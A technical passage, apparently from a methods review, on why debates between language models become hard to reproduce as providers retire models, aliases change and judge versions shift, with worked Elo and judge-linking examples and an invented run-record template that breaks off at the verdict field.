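A model's weights are its parameters. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The date for o3-mini comes from the August 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations*. By mid-November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included the model.

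Google changed the shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash twice. *Gemini 弃用*, an earlier Chinese edition of Google's shutdown list, gave only "February 2026 at the earliest". Google then told users the date would be 31 March, according to one of them in the forum thread *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, and later changed the date in its documentation to 1 June. AI Tools History Archive, a site that tracks such changes, lists the model as discontinued on that day.

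If o3-mini was withdrawn on schedule, four of the ten models that debated are no longer available. They filled 49 of the 120 places in the debates between different models, so between 25 and 49 of those 60 debates can't be rerun. Nor can 72 of the 180 self-debates, and that number will rise to 90 when GPT-4o mini is withdrawn in January. The paper appeared in May 2025, so readers had about nine months to rerun everything.

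Moving to a successor doesn't solve the problem for long. When OpenAI shut down an early GPT-4 snapshot in March 2026, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. It has since scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for December 2026 and GPT-4.1's for January 2027. OpenAI changes its recommendations even faster than it shuts down models. In August, it suggested replacing GPT-5 with gpt-5.6-sol, and by November it suggested gpt-6.1-sol instead. Two researchers who follow OpenAI's advice a few months apart may therefore replicate the same study with different models.

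A debate study of "the strongest models" can be out of date before it is published, because the strongest model changes quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead on its capability index between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks.

### Notice periods and archives

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. It gave three months' notice that GPT-4o mini would shut down on 14 October 2026. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gives no reason in its shutdown list.

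Anthropic commits to giving at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, according to *Anthropic models*, a page on an independent site. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 62 days. Many conferences take longer than that to review a paper, so a model may be gone by the time a reviewer asks for another experiment. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which a group planning a year of debates can use to choose its models. For Claude Haiku 5.5, that date is 7 October 2027.

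Retirement dates also depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while existing Google Cloud customers had until 23 August, according to Google's *Partner model deprecations*. Shutdown notices can be wrong. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that the company had announced an October shutdown for a model that had already stopped working in March. Sending a test request is the surest way to check whether a model is still available.

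A developer can close a model's API without deleting the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which customers must arrange with its sales team. Neither gives outside researchers a general right to run an old model.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) say it would help if providers let users choose an exact version, kept old versions available for a reasonable period, and gave credible assurances about both. They know of no provider of closed models that does all this. If a provider preserves the weights of a withdrawn model, it may still be possible to rerun a debate later, but only once the provider lets people use them.

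### Changes before the shutdown

A model's results can change long before its name is withdrawn. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Michaelov and colleagues recount that scores on a test of whether a number is prime differed by up to 60% between versions. Many readers took this to mean that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the original test was prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" would get full marks and one that always answers "not prime" would get none, although neither can distinguish primes from other numbers. The model's behaviour had changed between versions, but the test couldn't show that it had lost an ability.

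Narayanan and Kapoor could check their objection by trying numbers that weren't prime, because the models were still available. Both versions of GPT-3.5 have since been withdrawn. OpenAI shut down the March version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June version's shutdown for October. Someone who thought of the objection today could still find the flaw in the test from the old answers, but couldn't run the missing half, with numbers that weren't prime. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's forum asked whether anyone had kept outputs from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A month later, the request had no replies.

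A longer study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026), tracked four GPT models over the 18 months to December 2025. The models predicted a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current, from its chemical formula. The prompts and test materials stayed the same throughout. At some point in the period, each model's typical error differed from its own average by 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

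These are the largest deviations observed, so they include run-to-run variation as well as drift, and the smaller ones are hard to interpret. Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024, the date of a new GPT-4o snapshot. But it isn't clear that OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" to that snapshot. In a list that a user posted under *Deprecation notice* in 2026, the name refers to the August 2024 snapshot. Venugopal and colleagues recorded the version strings and other details that the API returned, which are the evidence needed to settle this.

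### An audit after ten weeks

*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a much faster loss, in a study of prompt analysis rather than debate. Each model read a prompt and listed the rules and conditions in it, each with a label. Sarkar repeated each request two to five times and scored pairs of lists by dividing the number of labels they shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, a list with labels A, B and C and one with A, B and D share two of four labels and score 0.5. Eight open-weight models, all reached through one commercial provider, had average scores between 0.39 and 0.96.

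Sarkar took these measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026. On 15 July the provider withdrew four of the eight models. By 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available.

Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs and could still analyze them in new ways. The prompts contained marked rules, so the models' lists could be checked for accuracy as well as consistency. On average, the models found 86% of the marked rules, but about one in five of the items they listed as copied matched nothing marked in the prompt. Accuracy and consistency also ranked some models differently. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B (0.80 against 0.77) but found fewer of the marked rules (84% against 94%).

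Other checks needed only the scores for each prompt. Sarkar drew prompts at random thousands of times and ranked the models again after each draw. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the draws, while each of the top two kept its place in only 68%. The ranking was therefore good evidence of which model was worst but weak evidence of which was best, and nobody could have discovered this from the eight averages alone.

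The saved data didn't show why some models had failed to answer. An earlier version of the study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the script stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged slow replies as connection failures. In a new test of eleven available models, one took 77.7 seconds to reply. The DeepSeek model had been withdrawn by then, so Sarkar couldn't retest it with a longer limit and retracted the claim. In a debate, the same limit would remove speeches from whichever model reasons longest.

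Sarkar also tested eleven available models on prompts without marked rules, but only four of them had been in the original ranking. Those four ranked similarly in both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.80. With so few models, even identical rankings would not have been significant at the usual 5% level, because 2 of the 24 possible orders are a perfect match or a perfect reversal, and one of those would occur by chance 8% of the time.

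Sarkar concludes that half of the original ranking now rests on models "nobody can re-examine". This goes too far, because all eight were open models. Anyone with the right hardware can still run Gemma 3 12B, which came second. But the version this provider served, with its particular precision and software, is gone, so a rerun from the published files might give somewhat different lists.

### What each record still allows

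For a debate study whose closed models are gone, the possibilities depend on what the researchers kept:

| What the researchers kept | What others can still do |
|---|---|
| Totals and averages | Check the arithmetic |
| Transcripts, votes and verdicts | Re-analyse the results, or give the old debates to a new judge |
| Also the prompts, settings and code | Replicate the study with other models |
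| Also the weights and software of open-weight debaters | Rerun the debates between those models |

The bottom row helps only if both debaters are still available. Debate data is particularly vulnerable to withdrawals because a debate can't be rerun if either model has been withdrawn, whereas in an ordinary test a withdrawal affects only the withdrawn model's results.

Withdrawal also affects rankings that add models over time, such as Cao and Zhao's. As providers withdraw old models, a new one has fewer of them to debate, and eventually none of the original opponents may be left. The notice period before a shutdown is the last chance to run debates between the old model and its successor.

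### Replicating a result with newer models

Nobody can now rerun all the debates about science-fiction stories from Khan and colleagues' February 2024 paper. The four models they used as debaters included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. When the paper appeared, GPT-4 Turbo existed only as two preview snapshots, and OpenAI shut down both in March 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 2.1 in July 2025. Of the four models, only Mixtral 8x7B has public weights.

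Other researchers can still test the claim that debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. Elasky and Nakasako ran debates with newer models and found that debate did not help the judge. One could conclude that debate stops working as models improve. But a new study usually differs from the old one in more than its models, and Khan and colleagues' own results show how much the other differences can matter:

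| Part of the protocol | In Khan and colleagues' debates | Why a change could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Only the debaters could read the story | A judge who already knows the answer has little to gain |
| Evidence | A program checked quotations | Judges were less accurate without quotations |
| Length | At most 150 words per speech | The model judge preferred longer arguments, even weaker ones |
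| Selection | Some debaters chose the best of several speeches | More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate |
| Rounds | Three | GPT-3.5 Turbo judged worse after the second |

The judge's accuracy without debate matters as well. Debate raised the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' model judges by 28 percentage points, from 48% to 76%. A newer judge that starts at 85% can gain at most 15 points. If debate raised its accuracy to 93%, the gain would be only eight points, even though debate would have removed about half of its errors, as it did for the earlier judges. A replication should therefore report the judge's accuracy with and without debate, as well as the difference.

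To separate the effect of the models from that of the protocol, researchers would ideally fill in four cells:

| | Original protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | Stored result | Impossible after withdrawal |
| Newer models | Still possible | Result of the new study |

Suppose debate raises the judge's score by 28 points in the top left cell and by nothing in the bottom right. If the gain is 20 points with newer models under the original protocol (bottom left), the change of models accounts for 8 points of the drop and the change of protocol for the other 20. If there is no gain, the change of models (including the judge, if it changed too) accounts for the whole drop. Finding out which explanation is right requires running the newer models under the original protocol, which is only possible with an exact record of it.

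The top right cell will stay empty permanently, so nobody can find out whether the new protocol would have harmed the original models as much as it harmed the newer ones.

A successful replication is easier to interpret than a failed one. If debate also helps the judge with newer models and a different protocol, the original result didn't depend on GPT-4 Turbo or on one set of prompts. A failed replication shows that the claim doesn't always hold, but not whether the change of models is the reason. The original result from 2024 could still be correct.

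### Open-weight or closed models

Michaelov and colleagues argue that researchers should use open-weight models whenever they can, and that reviewers may reject a paper that relies on closed models without addressing the risks. They write that research on a retired model "expires" with it. It is true that nobody can rerun debates with that model, but researchers can still re-analyze the stored debates and test general claims on new models.

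Open weights have advantages besides protecting against withdrawal. When a closed model wins a debate, an outsider can't tell whether it argued better or had help from a hidden instruction, filter or search tool. Closed services also give researchers little beyond the text. To see how close a judge came to choosing the other side, researchers need the probabilities behind its answer, which open weights provide in full.

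How much this matters depends on the aim. Michaelov and colleagues distinguish several, which correspond to different questions about debate:

| Question about debate | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a debater ever win with a false answer? | Yes | Yes |
| How often does this model win with one? | Only if its version is stable | Yes |
| Which of two models argues better? | Only if the versions are stable and nothing around the models interferes | Yes |
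| What happens inside the model when it defends a false answer? | No | Sometimes |

The main reason to use closed models anyway is that they are often the strongest. This matters most for research on oversight, since an honest debater might easily expose a weak opponent's lies but fail against a stronger one.

Michaelov and colleagues consider closed models suitable for showing that something is possible, for providing an upper baseline for open models, and for studying the effects of systems that people actually use. But they don't think a high reported score is reason enough to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't examine the system that produced it.

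Much of the disagreement goes away once a paper makes clear what its claim is about. "In spring 2025, GPT-4o mini's opening bets against a copy of itself averaged 67" describes one service at one time, so it stays true after January 2027. A general claim such as "Language models are overconfident in debates" is much easier to trust if others can test it on models they control.

They recommend that researchers without powerful hardware use companies that host open-weight models, but this does not resolve the versioning problem as fully as they say. Sarkar's provider was such a company, and it withdrew half of the ranked models in one day. Nearly all the suspected changes in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring affected hosted open-weight models. Open weights protect a study only if someone keeps a copy and can run it. At 16 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 12B takes up about 24 gigabytes, which fits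 on a single large graphics card. Mistral Large 3 takes up about 1,350 gigabytes, which is more than most university groups can run.

A study of closed models can include a few open-weight ones as a fixed point of comparison. Prasad and Nguyen did this, perhaps unintentionally. The weights of their three clearly identified open-weight debaters total about 150 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive. One of them, QwQ-32B, placed twelve opening bets in the ordinary self-debates, which averaged 70.8 with a standard deviation of 10.6. If nothing has changed and the bets are independent, the average in a rerun should be within about nine points of 70.8 95% of the time. If it is, a mistake in the new script becomes a less likely explanation for any large difference between the bets of GPT-4o mini and those of a successor.

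## Comparing debates across model versions and judges

Cao and Zhao's ranking combines new debates with stored ones. Such a ranking works only if each name in it refers to a single model and the judges of the new debates would have reached the same verdicts on the old ones.

### From win records to ratings

Win rates are a poor basis for a ranking when models face different opponents. Prasad and Nguyen paired models with similar records, so a model that won its early debates went on to meet stronger opponents. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each debater a strength, θ. The chance that debater i beats debater j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

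P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two debaters of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater whose strength is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. A program adjusts the strengths until the recorded wins and losses are as probable as possible.

Elo points are the same strengths multiplied by 400 / ln 10, or about 174. If two models have debated only each other, the gap between them is

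Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(wins / losses)

so a model that wins 75 debates out of 100 is 191 points ahead. Only differences have a meaning, because adding 100 points to every rating leaves all the predictions unchanged.

LMArena, which runs leaderboards based on people's votes between two models' answers, has open-source code called *Arena-Rank* that fits this statistical model and prints ratings with confidence intervals. Such software treats all results under one name as results of one model.

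### An alias that changes between two matches

Suppose a researcher refers to a model by an alias, A, which the provider later points to a new version. The old version beats model B in 70 of 100 debates, and the new version beats model C in 40 of 100.

| Record | Elo difference |
|---|---|
| A beats B, 70 to 30 | A is 147 above B |
| C beats A, 60 to 40 | C is 70 above A |
| Both, with A as one model | C is 218 above B |

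A lead of 218 points (the sum before rounding) means that C should beat B in 78% of their debates. But B and C may be equally strong. The two records would fit perfectly if the first version of A was 147 points above both of them and the second was 70 points below both. The ranking would then show the alias's 218-point drop as a difference between B and C.

The confidence interval does not show that the estimate is wrong. If all 200 debates are independent, the interval runs from about 116 to 319 points, and more debates would only narrow it around the same estimate.

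If the researcher labels the versions A1 and A2, the false conclusion disappears, but B and C can no longer be compared. The data form two separate groups, A1 with B and A2 with C. Raising the ratings of both A2 and C by 500 points changes none of the predictions, so the records contain no information about how the groups compare. Software may still print four ratings. If it starts all the models at the same value and adjusts them from there, C comes out 109 points above B, but that gap depends entirely on the starting values. Before reading a ranking, it is therefore worth checking that a chain of debates connects all the models.

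B and C could debate each other if both are still available. Otherwise they need a common opponent, D. If B and C each win 50 of 100 debates against D, the best estimate is that they are equal, with a 95% margin of about 96 Elo points either way. With 100 direct debates, the margin would be 68. D has to be one fixed version, such as a stored open-weight model, or B and C may not have faced the same opponent.

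The comparison through D also assumes that one number describes each debater. If B is good at exposing invented evidence and D invents a lot of it, B will do better against D than against most other models. Using several common opponents reduces this risk and makes it easier to see when the single-number model fits badly.

### Swapping sides

The judging panel in Prasad and Nguyen's study gave the Opposition 43 of 60 wins (71.7%), although the researchers had tried to write balanced motions. Between equal debaters, that win rate equals an advantage of 161 Elo points, which is larger than the gap between A's first version and B in the example.

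The usual protection is to hold each debate twice with the sides exchanged and to count a win only if the same model wins both times, as Moniri and colleagues did. Another possibility is to keep both verdicts, even when each model has won once, and add a side advantage, s, to the rating model:

log odds that i beats j = θᵢ − θⱼ + s, where i is the Opposition

This requires the winner and the sides for each debate, which a record that says only "draw" doesn't contain.

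Prasad and Nguyen gave the models each role about equally often (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was the Proposition six times and the Opposition seven). But they avoided rematches, so a model may have had the easier side against its weak opponents and the harder side against its strong ones. The side term lets a later researcher adjust for this.

Both halves of a swapped pair should run close together in time. If a provider points an alias to a different model after the first half, the second half uses that new model and the side advantage no longer cancels out.

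Swapping sides does not show where the advantage comes from. In Prasad and Nguyen's simultaneous debates, the Opposition couldn't benefit from answering last, but the judge prompt lists the Proposition's speech first in each round. If the transcripts used the same order, the judges always read the Opposition last. Giving the judges the same transcripts with the speeches in each round swapped would test whether reading order explains the advantage. This would require new verdicts but no new debates.

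Reading order can affect a judge's verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight models choose the better of two answers, then choose again with the order reversed. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge, changed 14.7%. These rates may not carry over to debates, but judging every transcript in both orders is a simple precaution.

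### The gap between debater and judge

Research on oversight needs a measure of how much weaker the judge is than the debaters, and therefore the exact version of each.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) gave each model two Elo ratings, one as a debater and one as a judge. Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge won by choosing the correct answer. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets. They plotted both ratings against the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, LMArena's leaderboard, as a rough measure of general ability.

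On three of the datasets, models with higher general ability were better judges, but their debater ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debater ratings to stay flat, since a stronger model also faces a stronger opponent. On the fourth dataset, both judge performance and debater ratings were mostly flat.

Engels and colleagues use such lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points. Their estimates are 51.7% for debate and 9.4% to 13.5% for three other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the work as finding that debate had the highest success rate at a given gap. But Engels and colleagues point out that a judge in a debate is right half the time by guessing, while random players almost never win the other games. The 51.7% estimate for debate is therefore hardly better than chance.

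The model with the highest general ability in the study was "chatgpt-4o-latest", an alias that OpenAI intended to keep pointing to newer versions. Engels and colleagues ran most of their experiments between 20 February and 20 April 2025. They acknowledge that OpenAI may have updated the model during that time, but they doubt that this affected the results much and treat all models as fixed. OpenAI did update it in late March, so the model's single point on the plot may combine a general rating from one version with debates by another.

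An error in this model matters more than an error in most others, because a point at the end of a line has more influence on its slope. For the thirteen models in the debates, an error of 100 points in the top model's judge rating would change the slope of an ordinary straight-line fit by 0.19, compared with 0.003 for the same error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in the middle of the range. Engels and colleagues had to leave Gemini Pro, the second-weakest of their fourteen models, out of the debates because OpenRouter had stopped offering it, so the fit also has one fewer point near its lower end.

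The general rating also needs a version and a date, because someone who looks up "chatgpt-4o-latest" on a leaderboard six months later may find the score of a different model from the one in the study.

A debater's rating also depends on the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) calculated their debaters' Elo ratings separately for a Gemini Pro 1.5 judge and a Gemini Pro 1.0 judge. Combining both judges' verdicts into one rating would have hidden any differences between the judges, just as an alias hides differences between model versions.

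### The judge as a measuring instrument

A judge turns a transcript into a verdict or a score, so if a researcher changes the judge halfway through a study, the results can change even if the debates haven't.

A forum user repeated the debate method of Du and colleagues on biographies of scientists. Models wrote and revised the biographies, and a judge model then answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to whether each biography was consistent with each fact on a list of known facts. The score was the proportion of "yes" answers, excluding the "uncertain" ones. As judges, different versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the same biographies very different scores, mainly because they differed in how often they answered "uncertain".

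Suppose a biography supports five of ten facts, contradicts one, and doesn't mention the other four. The score depends on what the judge does with those four:

| Answer for the missing facts | Yes | No | Uncertain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| No | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Uncertain | 5 | 1 | 4 | 83% |

The April 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo was the most lenient of the judges and usually answered yes. The forum user then added a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to answer "uncertain" if the fact and the biography neither supported nor contradicted each other. The same snapshot then answered "uncertain" more often than any other judge, while the added sentence made little difference to the answers of a GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot. A comparison of judges therefore applies to models with a particular prompt, and rewording the prompt can change the order of the judges.

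Even without any change of version or prompt, Prasad and Nguyen found that identical debates received different verdicts. Their six judges agreed unanimously on only 23 of 60 debates:

| Dissenting judges | Debates |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| One | 11 |
| Two | 19 |
| Three | 7 |

By these numbers, two judges picked at random from the panel agreed 70% of the time. This is weak agreement, since two judges guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, and more often if both favoured the Opposition. Prasad and Nguyen therefore based their main findings on the bets instead of the verdicts.

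The two copies of a model on the panel disagree because of run-to-run variation, but different models may also disagree because their standards differ. A reader can separate these two causes using the stored verdicts of all six judges, but not using only the winner of each debate.

Adding more copies of the same model to a panel of judges helps only a little. Yang and colleagues took the majority of repeated verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the copies mostly made the same mistakes.

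### What happens when the judge's version changes

Recent studies do not support the assumption that new model versions judge better than old ones, or even that they all become stricter. Each study had old and new versions judge the same texts, but none used debate transcripts.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined essay scores and reported that all five version changes in its audit shifted the judge's severity, though not all in the same direction. The shift was +45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and −133 points from 4.5 to 4.6. A shift of 133 points is about two-thirds of a step on each of the five parts of the marking scheme.

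*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that newer model versions weren't consistently better at judging whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, a model family was most accurate at version 3.6 and became worse in 3.7 and 3.8. With another prompt, its accuracy stayed at about 52% across the 3.x versions. An update that doesn't reduce a judge's accuracy with one prompt may therefore reduce it with another.

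Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tried to find out what kind of change an update makes. Three pairs of open-weight models, each an older and a newer version, scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The researchers describe the score that version v gives to a text x as

score = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) contains the judge's assessments of separate qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight of each quality, b moves all texts up or down together, and g turns the total into a score. An update can change any of these, and each change calls for a different response:

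| Change | What it might look like in debates | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (b) | The judge favours the Opposition more, but ranks the models in the same order | Estimate the shift and correct for it |
| Order (w) | Evidence counts for more than logic, and some models trade places | Judge the old transcripts again |
| Resolution (g) | Nearly all debates get the same score | Don't use this judge with this prompt |

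The newer Qwen version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly because of a uniform shift in its scores. The newer Mistral version largely stopped distinguishing between proposals and gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and could list defects, so someone who read only a few of its replies would not have noticed the problem. Paraphrasing the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the problem did not occur on a set of code reviews.

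Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions differed because one knew more than the other. Giving both the same background facts hardly reduced the gap. A general conversion from old scores to new ones corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the differences between individual proposals. Correcting old debate scores with a single number is therefore unlikely to work.

The software that reads the judge's reply can also affect the measured accuracy. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges discussed which of two answers was better. When Qwen3-1.7B discussed the answers with GLM-5.1, a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points after the first round. But when the parser couldn't read a verdict, the script recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and repeated the previous verdict in later rounds. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect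 replies that became readable. The script did not save the replies or record which ones the parser failed to read, and Yang and colleagues say that only a new run could show how often the script substituted a verdict.

### Linking an old judge to a new one

To keep results comparable, researchers can have the old and new judges assess a shared set of transcripts while both are available. Suppose each judges the same 200 debates:

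| | New judge: Proposition | New judge: Opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge: Proposition | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old judge: Opposition | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The Opposition's share of wins falls from 60% to 50%. Because both judges read the same debates, the estimate and its margin depend on the 40 verdicts that changed:

shift = (10 − 30) / 200 = −10 percentage points

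95% margin = 1.96 × √(10 + 30 − (10 − 30)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 6 percentage points

The Opposition's win rate is between 4 and 16 percentage points lower under the new judge. This margin of error assumes that the debates are independent, so if there are several debates on each motion, the researchers should calculate it by drawing whole motions rather than individual debates. Halving the margin would take about 800 debates.

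The old judge should also assess the set a second time with the same prompt. If it changes 28 of its 200 verdicts, much of the disagreement between the two judges could be run-to-run variation. But that variation would move verdicts in both directions about equally often, so the imbalance between 30 and 10 would still be evidence of a change in the judge.

If the new judge differs only in how it treats the two sides, a rating model can include a separate side advantage for each judge. The researchers then need to check each model separately. If one debater wins 30 of 40 debates under the old judge and 20 under the new one, while the others hardly change, a correction for sides won't help. The researchers would have to rejudge all the old transcripts with the new judge or publish a separate ranking for each judge.

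For a small study, judging every debate again is simplest. Prasad and Nguyen's debates cost only about $13 to generate. A shared set is more useful when there are thousands of long transcripts or when the original judges were people who are no longer available.

The shared transcripts should resemble the debates that the judge will later assess. Zhang and Yang included proposals chosen as clearly good or clearly flawed, and on that set the newer Gemma version looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations. On a broader set the difference was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. A set of one-sided debates could mislead in the same way, so the shared transcripts should also include close debates and cover all the motions and debaters. Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to recognise the kind of change, though measuring its size precisely can take more.

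If the old judge is no longer available, researchers can still run the new one on the old transcripts and compare its verdicts with the stored ones. But they can't measure how often the old judge would have given different verdicts on the same debate, or find out how it would have judged debates between newer models, whose speeches may be longer or better supported than any it had judged before.

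New verdicts on old transcripts also don't show what would have happened if the new judge had judged the debates from the start. In Cao and Zhao's tournament, the judge could ask for another round, so it influenced their length. Prasad and Nguyen's judges influenced later pairings, so with another panel some of the debates would never have taken place.

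## What to store and publish for each debate

Researchers can tell two versions of a model apart, or give an old and a new judge the same transcripts, only if a script saved the necessary details while the debates were running. Saving these details mostly takes planning, but publishing them is harder because a transcript can contain copyrighted text, personal data or arguments written to mislead.

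### A reproduction study in software engineering

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, carried out the review that Baltes and colleagues cite. The papers came from two 2024 conferences, and the number that could be tested shrank at every step:

| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Experiments with language models | 85 |
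| OpenAI models among them | 69 |
| Code and data that looked complete | 18 |
| Code that ran, after repairs | 5 |
| Results that fully reproduced | 0 |

Two of the last five studies reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce. The researchers repeated each experiment up to 30 times, within a limit of $500 per study, and checked whether the original result fell within a 95% interval calculated from the new results. One paper had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other programming languages. The interval from 15 new runs was 45.6% to 55.3%.

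The original result could still be right. The paper named only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a snapshot themselves (gpt-4-0613), and they also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either could explain the drop. The study is strong evidence that researchers keep incomplete records, but much weaker evidence about whether their findings were true.

A successful reproduction can be just as hard to interpret. For one configuration in another paper, precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs. The original result of 75.2% fell within that range, but almost any other plausible value would have too.

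Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 came with material too incomplete to use. Eight did not name their model, 29 reported the temperature, and 50 reported the prompts or their templates. One paper gave a dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in its text, but its published code did not specify the version.

Among the 18 papers with promising material, missing files caused problems in six, unspecified software versions in six, and code errors in five. Angermeir and colleagues fixed some of these problems by installing older software libraries and, in one case, rewriting missing evaluation code from its documentation. They could do nothing about withdrawn models, which affected five papers.

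Reviewers had given some of the papers a badge for reusable code and data, but a year later eight of these (about half) no longer met its requirements. Angermeir and colleagues also found no sign that papers with a fixed model version were more reproducible, but they had only five working studies to compare, too few to be likely to show a difference.

### Four layers

A run record for debates can have four levels: the dataset, the debate, the call and the verdict. A call is one request to a model and its reply. Each field belongs at the level where it can change. For example, a reseller can switch providers between two speeches, so the provider's name is stored with each call.

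DebateLedger shows the risk of keeping information only in a run's summary file. Li and colleagues had to interrupt and resume two runs through OpenRouter, and the provider counts in the summary files covered only the part of each run after its last resumption. They could still recalculate the total cost of each run because they had saved the cost with each debate.

The dataset layer contains the protocol, the code version, the dates and the exact wording of each motion in every language. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, held debates on 71 motions in six languages, which required 355 translations. If a translation is slightly easier to argue for than the English original, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the language.

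The debate layer contains the participants, their sides, the seed and any exclusions. Lai gave each model the same role in all six versions of a motion, so role assignment couldn't explain a difference between the Chinese and English debates. Readers can check this only if the record includes the roles for every debate.

Excluded debates should stay in the file, labelled as excluded. Lai kept the motions whose translations had failed a check and tested whether leaving them out changed the results. Abandoned runs should be listed too. Li and colleagues list five that stopped after 6 to 550 of 1,800 planned records, so readers can see that the researchers didn't drop the models in those runs because of their results.

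The call layer contains everything sent to a model and everything it returned. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript alone can't show why a debater changed its position. The debater may have responded to the evidence, or to a change in the prompt or in the text a search tool supplied.

The verdict layer records the judge's identity, the judge's prompt, the order in which the judge saw the speeches, and the raw answer. If a judge scores a debate more than once, each verdict needs its own entry. Lai's judge model scored 284 debates and rescored 20 of them to check its stability, which readers can evaluate only if they have both sets of scores.

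*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, recommends storing human judges' reasons and expertise as well as the winner. It also recommends linking each piece of evidence to its source and to the speech that used it. For debates between models, it recommends recording the prompts "if possible". That qualification is too cautious, since a script that sends a prompt can always save it.

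### An invented example

The following record describes one speech and one verdict. After each field comes the question it answers.

```yaml
# The models, provider and debate in this example are invented.
dataset:
  release: city-debates-1.2.0       # Edition of the data
  protocol: protocol-v4.md          # Rules of the debate
  code_commit: 8f3c2ab              # Code that built the prompts
  motions: motions-v3.csv           # Exact wording of the motions
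  motions_sha256: 91b07e...         # Checksum to confirm this is the intended list
  dates_utc: 2026-09-14/2026-09-18  # Dates the study ran
```

debate:
  id: d0417                         # Which debate is this?
  motion: m12                       # What was it about?
  proposition: model-a              # Who argued for the motion?
  opposition: model-b               # Who argued against it?
  script_seed: 7731                 # Can the script repeat its own choices?
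  status: complete                  # Did the debate finish?
  excluded: no                      # Is it in the results? If not, why?

call:
  id: d0417-c04                     # Which request is this?
  purpose: opposition rebuttal      # Which speech did it produce?
  request: d0417-c04-request.json   # What exactly did the model receive?
  requested_model: model-b-latest   # Which model did the script ask for?
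  returned_model: model-b-0902      # Which model does the provider report?
  provider: Examplehost             # Who ran it?
  temperature: 0.7                  # How random was the choice of words?
  max_output_tokens: 4096           # How long could the reply be?
  started_utc: 2026-09-15T14:03:22Z # Could an update have affected it?
  seconds: 31.8                     # Was it close to the time limit?
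  tokens_in: 2914                   # Does the length fit the saved request?
  tokens_reasoning: 1120            # Did the model reason first?
  tokens_answer: 486                # How long was the speech?
  stop_reason: finished             # Did a limit cut it off?
  errors: attempt 1 timed out       # Did the script have to try again?
  reasoning_text: withheld          # Why is there no reasoning to read?
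  response: d0417-c04-response.json # What exactly came back?

verdict:
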